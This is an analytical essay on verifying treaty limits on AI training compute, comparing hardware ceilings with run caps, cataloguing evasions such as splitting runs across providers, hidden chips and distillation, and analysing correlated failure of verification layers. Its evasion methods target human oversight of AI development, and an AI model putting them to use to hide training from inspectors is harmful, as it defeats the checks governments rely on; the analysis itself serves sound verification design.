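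The paper argues that this would work but doesn't test it on real or simulated records. Its example limits would miss RAND's split run, because the limit for a single job, 10^24 FLOP, is a hundred times the size of each piece, and the limit for the total, 10^26 FLOP, is 170 times the size of the whole run. The speed test wouldn't catch it either. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that training a frontier model takes at least three years, which for 10^26 FLOP means about 10^18 FLOP/s. A thousand H100s at 50% utilisation reach half of that.

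Lower limits would catch the run, but also almost everyone else. If the limit for the total were 10^22 FLOP, the developer would exceed it as soon as the second piece began. At the same ratio, the limit for a single job would be 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 performs in a little over two days. The speed limit would be about a tenth of one H100's speed. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but that reasoning fails if the system flags anyone who rents a single chip.

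A simpler system could add up only each customer's chip-hours across all providers. Performing 10^22 FLOP takes about 5,600 H100-hours, so this would flag any customer who used eight H100s for a month. Many of these customers would only be running existing models. The records would show that the customer in RAND's example had enough compute to break the rule, but not that the 58 jobs had trained one model. To prove that, an inspector would have to find that each job started from the file the previous one had saved.

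All of this depends on recognising that the 58 orders came from one customer. A developer could prevent the orders from being added together by buying each piece through a different front company, unless the identity checks uncovered the common owner.

Splitting a run into simultaneous pieces leaves a different trace, because the sites have to exchange updates. Seferis and Fist argue that a developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity but can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth it needs. This is mostly right about compute but not about bandwidth, which low-communication training was designed to reduce. They acknowledge that their method would fail if the sites hardly needed to communicate, but they considered this unproven for large models because the experiments they cite used models with no more than a billion parameters. The later Covenant-72B run trained a far larger model.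 With the compression its developers used, each update would be only one or two gigabytes, which isn't much for a customer who handles images or video. The regular timing of the exchanges might still reveal the run, but Rahman expects developers who want to avoid regulation to arrange their hardware to avoid detection.

### When the developer owns the data centre

Cloud rules are designed for providers and developers that are separate companies with separate interests, but some are not. Google builds data centres for its own AI, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. A provider in this position profits when the developer moves faster, so it has a reason to overlook a violation or help hide it.

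Heim and colleagues would count companies that supply their own computing as providers, so that a developer couldn't avoid the rules by calling its work internal. They also suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers, and rules to keep such a company's computing business independent of its AI development. Governments could license data centres, as some do with other critical infrastructure. The operator of a licensed data centre would have to report its chips and accept spot checks, and could lose the licence or access to new chips for lying.

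With those additions, the cloud scheme starts to look like the MIRI draft, which applies to chips regardless of who owns or rents them. Independent inspection therefore seems unavoidable for the largest developers. Cloud companies' records are still useful for monitoring everyone who rents chips, so inspectors could concentrate on sites that nobody else monitors.

### Keeping code and weights secret

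Letting rival governments examine training code and collect finished models creates a risk of theft. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information. Their draft limits copying and keeps storage devices in the building, but inspectors can remember what they read. The technical body would also hold checkpoints from many companies, which would make it an attractive target for hackers.

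The draft's limits make this less serious, because code that uses only approved methods should contain few secret ones, and a model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would usually be well behind today's best. The training data might be more valuable. It could include medical records, trade secrets or classified material, so the draft requires safeguards that match the data's sensitivity.

Military and intelligence data centres are harder to accommodate. The draft allows sensitive sites to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automatic checks. Governments would probably reject the agreement without this exception. But the exception relaxes inspection where a government could most easily hide a run, and it depends on the technical methods that are least ready.

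Cloud companies see much less, which is the main reason to use them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report a customer only when they had good reason to suspect a violation. Foreign customers may still not trust them. Heim and colleagues cite a Chinese law that requires citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services, and secret US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European privacy law could also prevent American providers from reporting on customers in the EU. For allied countries, Heim and colleagues propose that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information.

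Trusted execution environments may eventually make it easier to check runs without exposing developers' secrets. These are protected areas of a chip that can prove which program ran without revealing its data. A developer could use one to show that a run had stayed below a limit. According to Ansari, however, the version on Nvidia's H100 doesn't yet work across many chips, which a large training run would require. These environments are also vulnerable to the physical attacks that threaten chip licences.

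### Delay, favouritism and concentrated power

Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors and gives the developer no right of appeal. An inspector could therefore block a run by doing nothing, and a month's review of our company's two-day run would take fifteen times as long as the training. The draft softens this by exempting runs below 10^22 FLOP and by letting the technical body create categories, such as medical technology, in which it normally approves runs. A deadline would also help, but the rules would have to specify what happens when it passes. Automatic approval would reward developers who swamped the inspectors with complicated applications, while automatic refusal would still let inspectors block a run by doing nothing. Automatic approval seems tolerable for runs near 10^22 FLOP, but much less so near 10^24.

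Inspectors might also favour their own side. Each represents a government whose companies compete with the applicant, and either could invent a safety concern. The other country could retaliate, which might keep both honest or stop all approvals. Some cloud companies have a similar conflict of interest, because they rent chips to rivals of their own AI businesses. A provider could learn how much a competitor was training and delay its runs. Heim and colleagues note that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it, and suggest similar rules for cloud providers.

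Smaller companies worry that only the largest companies can afford compliance. The same paper replies that its scheme would affect only workloads costing tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. That reply doesn't work for MIRI's approval threshold, which a start-up or university could reach with eight chips in a month. A lower threshold makes the cap safer but brings in many applicants who can't afford lawyers or withstand long delays.

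Critics also fear that a body with the power to approve AI training could serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk and suggest shared control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. They argue that having no agreement would be worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely without the agreement, since otherwise approval creates a new power over research without removing a greater one. The draft also allows exceptions above 10^24 FLOP for activities that the Director-General considers safe, unless a member of the Executive Council objects. As long as the council consists of only the United States and China, they could agree to exempt each other's projects while the ban still applied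 to everyone else.

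## Which evasions does each limit stop, and what gets past both?

A run cap stops developers from training for too long on chips that inspectors can monitor. A hardware ceiling mainly helps inspectors find chips that are hidden from them. Both limits work poorly against a developer who splits a run into pieces. Neither properly counts several ways of improving a model that use little compute, so the MIRI draft adds rules on post-training, techniques and research.

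### Seven ways to break the rules

The table assumes limits like those in the MIRI draft and tools that exist today. "Blocks" means the limit keeps the developer from finishing a forbidden run. "Reveals" means the limit produces evidence, which somebody has to notice and act on.

| Evasion | Hardware ceiling | Run cap |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips | Reveals large sites and chips with a sales record | Does nothing, because nobody applies for approval |
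| Smuggled chips | Reveals that chips are missing, but often not where they went | Does nothing |
| Over-long use of permitted chips | Does nothing in a declared facility; slows a 10^24 FLOP run to two years on 16 unmonitored chips | Blocks it in a declared facility; does nothing elsewhere |
| False declarations | Reveals false chip counts if inspectors check a sample | Reveals false accounts of the chips' work if inspectors can repeat some of it |
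| Division into small runs | Does nothing if the chips are in declared facilities | Reveals it only if somebody links the pieces |
| Training at several sites | May reveal the extra chip purchases | Blocks it at declared sites if inspectors recognise the work; does nothing at hidden ones |
| Open withdrawal | Does nothing to stop it, though a limit on chip production would leave the country with fewer chips | Does nothing |

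Most of the useful entries are marked "reveals", so much depends on what governments do after they discover an evasion. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation, and leave open what response would deter the next one.

Chip licences would improve the entry on smuggling, and flexHEG's receipts the one on divided runs, but only for chips made with those features.

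Scher and colleagues accept that their checks on secret cheating can't prevent a country from withdrawing and openly breaking the limits. Their draft relies instead on sanctions and, if those fail, on other countries disrupting the project. The chip registry would still help those countries locate the chips, which are easier to disable when they are in a few large buildings. The countries would have to act fast, since a training run at the largest sites could exceed even 10^27 FLOP within days.

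### Getting more from an existing model

A developer can also obey both limits and still get a more capable model than the cap's designers wanted to allow. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to do this: fine-tuning a model, training a new model with the help of an old one, enlarging a trained model, and using more compute on each answer. The paper's figures come from experiments up to 2024, many of them on small models.

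Fine-tuning becomes a loophole when a developer takes a model just below a threshold and keeps training it, because the two stages together may exceed the threshold even if neither does alone. The EU adds the stages together, but Biden's executive order didn't say whether to. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it totals more than 15% of the original training compute. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so they reason that an improvement has to be about 2% to be clearly real, which takes 14.4% more compute under the scaling law they use. Exempting smaller amounts of fine-tuning would spare most of the people who made the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

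However, some fine-tuning uses far less compute than the 15% threshold and still makes a big difference. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek made its R1-Zero model with 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. That was 3.75% of the pre-training compute. The 15% rule would have excluded this training, which taught R1-Zero to work through hard problems step by step. Heim and Koessler would leave post-training out of the count, but they cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

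These gains do level off. In the reinforcement-learning paper's experiments, which included a 100,000-hour run, results followed an S-shaped curve towards a maximum that depended on the training method. A developer who keeps the same method therefore gets less and less from extra compute, but a better method can raise the maximum.

In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. One of their examples is Orca, a small model that learned from OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute to train. But a new model that takes less compute isn't necessarily as good as its teacher, and some of their examples show only that the new model was smaller. In a comparison of models with equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute,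 a reduction by a factor of two and a half.

The savings also depend on the goal. In one study of a related technique, which reuses a trained system to train a new one, matching the old system took 10 to 15 times less compute than starting from scratch, but surpassing it took only two to five times less. This is somewhat reassuring for MIRI, which worries mainly about systems far beyond today's.

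A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. Under a ban, training the hidden teacher would already be illegal, but developers could still use powerful models that anyone can download as teachers. If a tenfold reduction in training compute were realistic, a student trained with 10^24 FLOP might perform like a model that took 10^25.

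Model expansion looks like a smaller problem. The developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, and the enlarged model then learns faster than it would from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the training compute. Even at the top of that range, a 10^24 FLOP run would only match a run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP from scratch. Ordinary progress in training methods would produce the same gain in less than eight months at the tenfold yearly rate that Ho considers most likely.

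### More compute for each answer

Neither limit restricts how much compute a model in a declared facility uses to answer a question. The model could, for example, write a thousand solutions to a problem and choose the best. Relying on a 2023 estimate, Pistillo and Villalobos think that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer can make up for training with about 100 times less compute. Beyond that, the gains usually stop, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer could replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

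They propose converting the extra compute into training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the usual amount on each answer would count as a 10^26 FLOP model. But the conversion rate isn't fixed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a weak model mostly repeats its mistakes however often it tries, a moderately skilled one can gain a lot from more attempts, and a very good one has little left to gain. The same model can be weak at one task and very good at another. A low run cap might therefore keep a model from doing the hardest tasks even with unlimited time to answer, but it would be hard to predict which tasks those would be.

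Another obstacle is that a model using 1,000 times the compute on each answer can serve only a thousandth as many people with the same chips. That would deter a company with a public chatbot, but perhaps not a government or criminal group that wanted a few very valuable answers. The hardware ceiling would at least limit how many such answers an unmonitored cluster could produce.

Declared facilities would need separate rules on how people use models. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for this, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, and finds that the technology needed for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a well-resourced government running its own models. Anyone able to fine-tune a model could also remove the safeguards inside it, though controls on the surrounding platform might still work.

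### Many small experiments

Better training methods let a developer do more with the same permitted compute, and finding them may not take much hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the resources used to develop each. Half would still have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. MIRI's ceiling allows twice as many chips without monitoring. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

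They might still slow it somewhat. For innovations that needed significant resources, the requirements doubled every year, so a fixed limit would hinder more and more of this work. The reinforcement-learning experiments also showed that a method that does better in small runs can do worse in large ones, so a cheater with a few chips could choose the wrong method. But the same experiments showed that the early part of a run can predict the rest, which would reduce the need for full-scale tests.

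### MIRI's extra rules

The draft bans post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a rule meant for models that people have already downloaded. The ban would probably cover model expansion as well as fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's example suggests MIRI's limit is fairly loose. If R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used its chips as efficiently as V3's pre-training did, it took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A slightly smaller run would have been legal with approval, and the developer could have followed it with another. The 15% rule would allow more for a model of V3's size, about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it counts all rounds of fine-tuning together. MIRI could do the same without raising its limit.

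Runs above 10^22 FLOP are also limited to techniques on an approved list. The draft's broad definition of training methods includes model design, the training algorithm and how a developer generates data, so officials could use the list to forbid distillation. The list doesn't restrict prompting or other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, and it doesn't apply to runs below 10^22 FLOP, so researchers could still test new ideas in those runs. It would also delay harmless techniques along with dangerous ones. Even a technique that made models safer would need the technical body's approval, which either the United States or China could veto.

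The draft covers the small experiments by restricting research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, and advances in AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it doesn't advance general abilities. A division of the technical body would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

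Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here. If methods kept improving, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers too, which might be impossible and which the authors consider morally undesirable. They also worry about a sudden breakthrough that defeats the limits, and about other kinds of AI that need far less compute than today's.

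Enforcement would depend on officials interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But if eight H100s are enough for half of past innovations, many people outside those companies could do forbidden research. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Interviews and employment records would also miss research that AI systems carried out on their own.

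*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) agrees that better algorithms can improve models without more compute. It notes, however, that governments rarely monitor such research, because monitoring raises political and practical problems, including fears of harming innovation and a shortage of people qualified to do it. It would also be hard to decide which research to monitor, because a method that helps a drug-discovery model learn from less data might work just as well in a general-purpose model.

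The closest American precedent for a ban on AI research also has an unresolved legal problem. Under a 1946 law, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI research would face the same question, with the added difficulty that much of the knowledge is already held privately. It is also uncertain how much a ban would slow progress, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave to future work.

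### Is compute worth limiting at all?

All these rules try to repair a system that counts training compute, but Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute is a poor guide to risk. Small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to better data and training methods. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at a given scale. The EU and the Biden administration did not justify their thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, respectively. Problems such as toxic text and leaks of private data already occur in models far below both thresholds.

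The comparisons between models are weaker evidence than they look because they count parameters rather than compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough data. The models compared are also below the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues likewise found only a loose link between compute and performance. The point about prediction is harder to answer, and MIRI accepts it. Hooker concludes from it that any fixed threshold is likely to be in the wrong place, while MIRI concludes that the threshold should be low.

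Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves automatically to cover a set percentage of each year's models, together with a risk index that combines several measures. This could work well for choosing which models to inspect, but not for a ban meant to keep capabilities from advancing, because the threshold would rise as developers trained bigger models.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks what thresholds can and should do. They see a threshold as a first filter that identifies models for regulators to look at and makes developers study the risks. Precautions can start automatically, as long as regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because these have consistently been the frontier language models. It concedes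 that smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones.

A filter is less useful if it catches too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028, 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP and 81 would exceed 10^26. Regulators could raise the threshold to keep their workload manageable, but better training methods are making the models below it more capable. Ansari cites work by Puri showing that models well below current thresholds can already pose significant safety risks. Puri also warns that lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

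Catching a harmless model by mistake does much less harm under a filter than under a ban, because a filter makes the developer go through a review, while a ban stops anyone from training the model without an exemption. The first-filter argument therefore supports MIRI's approval band much better than its outright ban.

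## Do the two limits fail independently?

A second limit adds most when it catches violations that the first misses. It is less likely to do so if the same things defeat both limits, and this overlap can matter more than how reliable each limit is on its own.

### The probability of missing a violation

Suppose the hardware ceiling misses a violation with probability p, and the run cap misses it with probability q. If the failures are independent, meaning that one failing doesn't change the chance that the other fails, both limits miss the violation with probability p × q. With the invented figures p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the two limits together would miss 6% of violations, compared with 20% for the ceiling alone.

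Now suppose that a single event, such as the theft of a key that both checks rely on, has a probability of 0.1 and always defeats both limits. To keep the comparison fair, each limit's overall failure rate stays the same. When the common cause is absent, the ceiling then fails 0.1 ÷ 0.9 of the time, or about 11%, and the run cap fails 0.2 ÷ 0.9 of the time, or about 22%. The joint figure becomes:

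probability that both miss = 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.11 × 0.22) ≈ 0.12

Twice as many violations get through, although each limit works as well on its own as before. An authority that tested each limit separately would see no difference between the two cases.

A common cause also makes improvements less effective. If the limits failed independently, halving both failure rates would cut the chance that both fail from 0.06 to 0.015. With a common cause, halving only the rates of separate failures would cut it from 0.12 to just under 0.11.

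The true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It would be 0.2 if the run cap failed whenever the ceiling did, and below 0.06 if beating one check made the other more likely to work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Mauricio Baker of RAND and several colleagues, gives an example of the second case. A government could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and someone at one of them might report the project.

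### Two locks or two doors

Multiplying p by q makes sense only if a cheater has to beat both limits, and usually a cheater has to beat only one. A cheater with hidden chips only has to evade the search for hardware, because inspectors can't check training on chips they haven't found. If a cheater instead breaks the run cap on declared chips, the chip count is correct and only the checks on runs can catch the violation.

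Both limits depend on finding hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart propose a procedure for detecting large runs in which inspectors locate the chips, set aside sites that are too small to matter, and check what the remaining sites are doing. Inspectors cannot check a site they failed to locate. Baker and colleagues point out that a limit on how many chips someone owns needs only a declaration and a search for hidden hardware. A rule on training needs that search too, along with checks on the declared chips. Every hidden site that the search misses is therefore a failure of both limits.

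The table applies the invented failure rates to each route, assuming that the ceiling covers only unmonitored chips, as MIRI's does. The last column assumes that the cheater knows which route is safer.

| Rules in force | Chance of missing a run on hidden chips | Chance of missing a run on declared chips | Chance of missing a well-informed cheater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling only | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
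| Run cap only | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Adding the second limit helps a great deal, because either limit alone leaves one way of cheating completely open. But the layered design still misses 30% of well-informed cheaters, five times the 6% that multiplying the two limits' failure rates would give. Reducing the failure rate for hidden chips from 0.2 to 0.05 wouldn't help against these cheaters, because they would already be using declared chips. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a set of checks by its weakest part.

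A government would probably find it easier to cheat by hiding chips, because satellites are poor at detecting small or disguised sites, while an ordinary company may find it easier to misreport what its declared chips are doing. Which limit is easier to evade can therefore depend on who is cheating.

A cheater could also use both routes at once. Suppose inspectors notice unexplained computing only when it exceeds 10^24 FLOP at hidden sites or 10^24 FLOP at declared ones. Someone could perform 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP at each kind of site and combine the results into a run almost twice the permitted size. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check so that two undetected violations can't add up to a large one, but inspectors may not be able to measure that precisely.

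As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, if the tracking of new chips works, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. But any chips they miss stay outside both limits until the chips wear out or somebody reveals them. If inspectors can't tell what a declared facility is doing, they can at least cut its power, which they can't do at a site they don't know about.

Chips could have locks that stop them from working without a licence. A cheater would then have to unlock the chips as well as hide them. If the locks failed 30% of the time, independently of the search, the chance of missing a run on hidden chips would fall from 0.2 to 0.06. Baker and colleagues call this redundancy only partial. Someone must first find every factory to make sure that its chips have locks, and perhaps also find the older clusters, whose chips don't have them.

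### Weaknesses that both limits share

Some events would weaken both limits at once, whichever route the cheater chose. The last column lists checks that might still work.

| Shared weakness | Effect on the hardware ceiling | Effect on the run cap | What might still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in a single chip registry | Missing chips don't count towards the limit | Inspectors don't know to monitor them | Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |
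| Theft of one vendor's signing key | Altered firmware can report false locations | The same firmware can report false usage | Counts by hand, cameras and power meters |
| One team of inspectors for both checks | A bribed or careless team can approve a false count | The same team can approve a false account of a run | A second team that answers to another government |
| A state that obstructs inspectors | They can't count chips | They can't check work | Foreign sales records, satellites and spies |
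| Withdrawal from the agreement | The limit no longer applies | The limit no longer applies | Intelligence, and an old registry that shows where chips used to be |
| Cheaper training | A smaller hidden cluster is enough | A permitted run achieves more | Lower limits, up to a point |
| Training spread over many sites | Each site can stay below the limit | Each site's work looks harmless | Purchase records and people who know about the project |

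Some of these shared weaknesses are part of the proposals' design. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and six include both. Using the same registry and staff for both limits saves money and spares data centres a second set of visitors, but it increases the risk of common-cause failure.

Most of the tools also depend on only a few companies making advanced chips. Ansari notes that China is investing heavily to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. If China succeeded, the registry would lose its best source of information, and nobody abroad could require new chips to contain a meter or a lock.

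Spreading training over many sites may prove harder to deal with. Ansari thinks that if the technique continues to scale, frontier training could become much harder to detect physically within a decade. He also cites Mueller, who is more sceptical and argues that AI computing is ordinary distributed computing, so governing it would require total control over networks of computers. Mueller considers that unrealistic at best. If he is right, both limits would fail for the same reason, and combining them wouldn't help.

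The choice of tools still affects whether the two limits fail together. The worst pair is probably a location check and a training meter that both run on the chip's own firmware, since a single stolen key or manufacturing flaw would defeat both. Counting chips by hand and metering a building's electricity would avoid that problem, but the host government could stop both by denying inspectors access to the site.

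Factory and sales records held abroad and whistleblowers inside the developer seem to be the pair with the fewest weaknesses in common. They involve different people in different countries, and neither depends on secure chips. The pair would be weakest against a small, trusted group that used chips bought before record-keeping began.

### What engineers have learned about backups

Nuclear engineers have studied common causes of failure for decades. One of their standard tools, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed fraction, beta, of each component's failures comes from causes that also disable its backup. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts to start them, and beta is 0.1. Both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent.

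The method carries over to a layered design, but the values of beta estimated for pumps don't. Engineers can estimate beta from long records of similar pumps in similar plants, and there is no comparable record of attempts to evade limits on AI computing. A cheater would also look for a time when one limit isn't working and then evade the other, whereas pump failures aren't deliberately timed to happen when the backup is out of service.

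*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a program at once and accepting the majority's answer, and some forms of this idea were already in use on aircraft and railways. They hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes.

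Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. They compared the results with those of another program that had already passed several million tests.

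Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of the tests. If the programs failed independently, their separate failure rates would lead us to expect about 127 tests on which two or more failed together. There were 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from the University of California, failed on all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, they would probably not have coincided even once. Program 24 failed 260 times but never on the same test as any of the Virginia programs, which is close to what independence predicts. A designer who knew only the average correlation couldn't have told which pair to choose.

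About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately still make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and corrected.

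Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one small application, and they thought that using more versions might still achieve the necessary reliability. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

The experiment is most relevant to tools that do the same job, such as two programs that estimate training compute from the same power readings. Counting chips and interviewing engineers are less likely to fail together because the tasks are so different. But the radar tests were random, while a cheater would search for the rare situation in which both checks fail, so even a small overlap in their failures could matter a lot.

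The same caution applies to software that inspectors might use. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), AI has made programs so cheap that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same one. An authority could have AI write several versions of its software, but versions from a single model might well share mistakes.

Copies of the same chip are an even clearer case, because a flaw in the design of the chip's meter would be in every copy. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that spare hardware works well when parts wear out independently, but that this doesn't directly follow for design faults.

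Designers also have to decide what happens when two checks give conflicting results. Knight and Leveson report that Swedish railways used a pair of programs to control signals, and turned the signals red whenever the programs gave different results. A treaty could similarly require a pause if a site's electricity use didn't match its registered chips. This would cause more false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flagged 5% of honest sites, together they would flag nearly 10%. Baker and colleagues would therefore start by asking for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious area more closely, and order a pause only in extreme cases.

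### When an extra layer makes things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, summarises Sagan's reasons as common-mode error (an added guard might be working for the terrorists), social shirking (guards might relax because they expect others to stay alert) and overcompensation (managers might take more risks because they feel better protected). Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses. The simulation shows how the problem could arise, but because the system is generic, it can't show how common the problem is at real sites.

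A larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor. If each guard had an independent 1% chance of being one, a force of five would include at least one traitor about 5% of the time, and a force of 50 about 40% of the time. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, argued that a larger force also makes it possible to post guards in pairs, so that one traitor is never alone at a critical point. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes.

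This debate applies fairly well to the people who enforce AI limits. Every added inspector who reads code or handles a signing key is another person someone could bribe. The MIRI draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run, which works somewhat like Bunn's pairs, and two people from rival governments are less likely to conspire than two from the same office.

Shirking and overcompensation are more speculative here, because nobody has run a layered design. Staff who count chips might overlook a small discrepancy because they expect the run inspectors to catch any misuse. Governments might mistake dependent layers for redundant ones and tolerate a larger hidden stock of chips because they trust the run cap, which can't reach those chips.

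Baker and colleagues warn that devices installed to monitor AI chips could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. If the same device supplied evidence for both limits, a hidden flaw in it would be another way for both limits to fail together.

### Are there really six layers?

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers for verifying rules on AI. Their proposal covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it isn't designed to enforce a ceiling as low as MIRI's.

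They divide the task into four parts. Inspectors must confirm that declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared chips ran no other large jobs, and that no large hidden clusters exist. A full layer has to handle all four, so in principle it could verify compliance without help from the other layers.

| Layer | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Honest chip designers and factories, secret keys, and firmware that owners can't replace |
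| Network taps, which record data passing between chips | Taps that both sides trust, readable data, and secure computers to analyse it |
| Sensors for power use and other physical signs | Accurate estimates of the computing that declared work needs, and secure computers to repeat some of it |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who know about a violation and can report it safely |
| Interviews with staff | Employees who know about a violation and can't lie convincingly |
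| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking |

Baker and colleagues collected tools from earlier research and other fields, looked for ways to defeat each one, and interviewed 18 experts. They then grouped the stronger tools by similar assumptions, with as little overlap between groups as possible. This reasoning is a sensible way to look for independent layers, but they report no data on how often two layers fail together. They acknowledge in a footnote that the chance of detecting several small violations would depend on how closely the detection probabilities are correlated.

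Their own analysis suggests that the layers overlap considerably. The taps and sensors both need access to the data centre and secure computers for analysis. They also share many security problems with the chip-based layer, because every technical layer needs trustworthy hardware and software. A small, carefully vetted group of cheaters could defeat all three layers that depend on people, although intelligence agencies at least don't need the host government's permission.

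A rough calculation shows that more violations go undetected when layers fail together. If each of the six layers missed 30% of violations independently, fewer than one violation in 1,000 would get past all six. If the two layers built around taps and sensors always failed together, and so did the three that depend on people, there would be only three independent groups, and 2.7% of violations, or about one in 37, would get past them all. The real rate would probably fall between these two figures, unless a common cause such as withdrawal defeated every layer.

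The overlap is greatest for hidden hardware, which matters most to both limits. The chip-based layer would use locked chips. Of the two layers with outside devices, one would track chips from the factory and the other would use locked servers, though Baker and colleagues say the two layers could equally well swap these tools. Locked chips and locked servers both need protection against tampering. None of the three methods deals well with chips hidden before the treaty began, so the search for those would depend heavily on people.

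Those people could also strengthen the technical layers. A government that wanted to alter a chip's design would need engineers, and an interviewee with manufacturing experience said that such a change would normally leave a paper trail and require several approvals. Anyone involved could report it. This dependence between layers helps inspectors, because an attempt to defeat one layer creates evidence that they could find through another.

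Large AI projects have so far had many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 report lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues expected AI to reduce the number of people needed, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Builders, electricians and maintenance staff would still know that a data centre existed, but they might not know what it was training.

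Some layers are also closer to ready than others. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, while Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the chip and sensor layers until engineers solve several open problems. An agreement signed soon would therefore begin with the three layers that all rely on people, and gain more diverse protection only later.

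### What red teams would have to measure

A red team is a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. Baker and colleagues recommend building pilot systems, having world-class red teams attack them, and only then mass-producing the equipment. The teams could come from intelligence agencies or an international competition. To estimate how correlated the two limits' failures are, they would have to do more than test whether each tool can be beaten.

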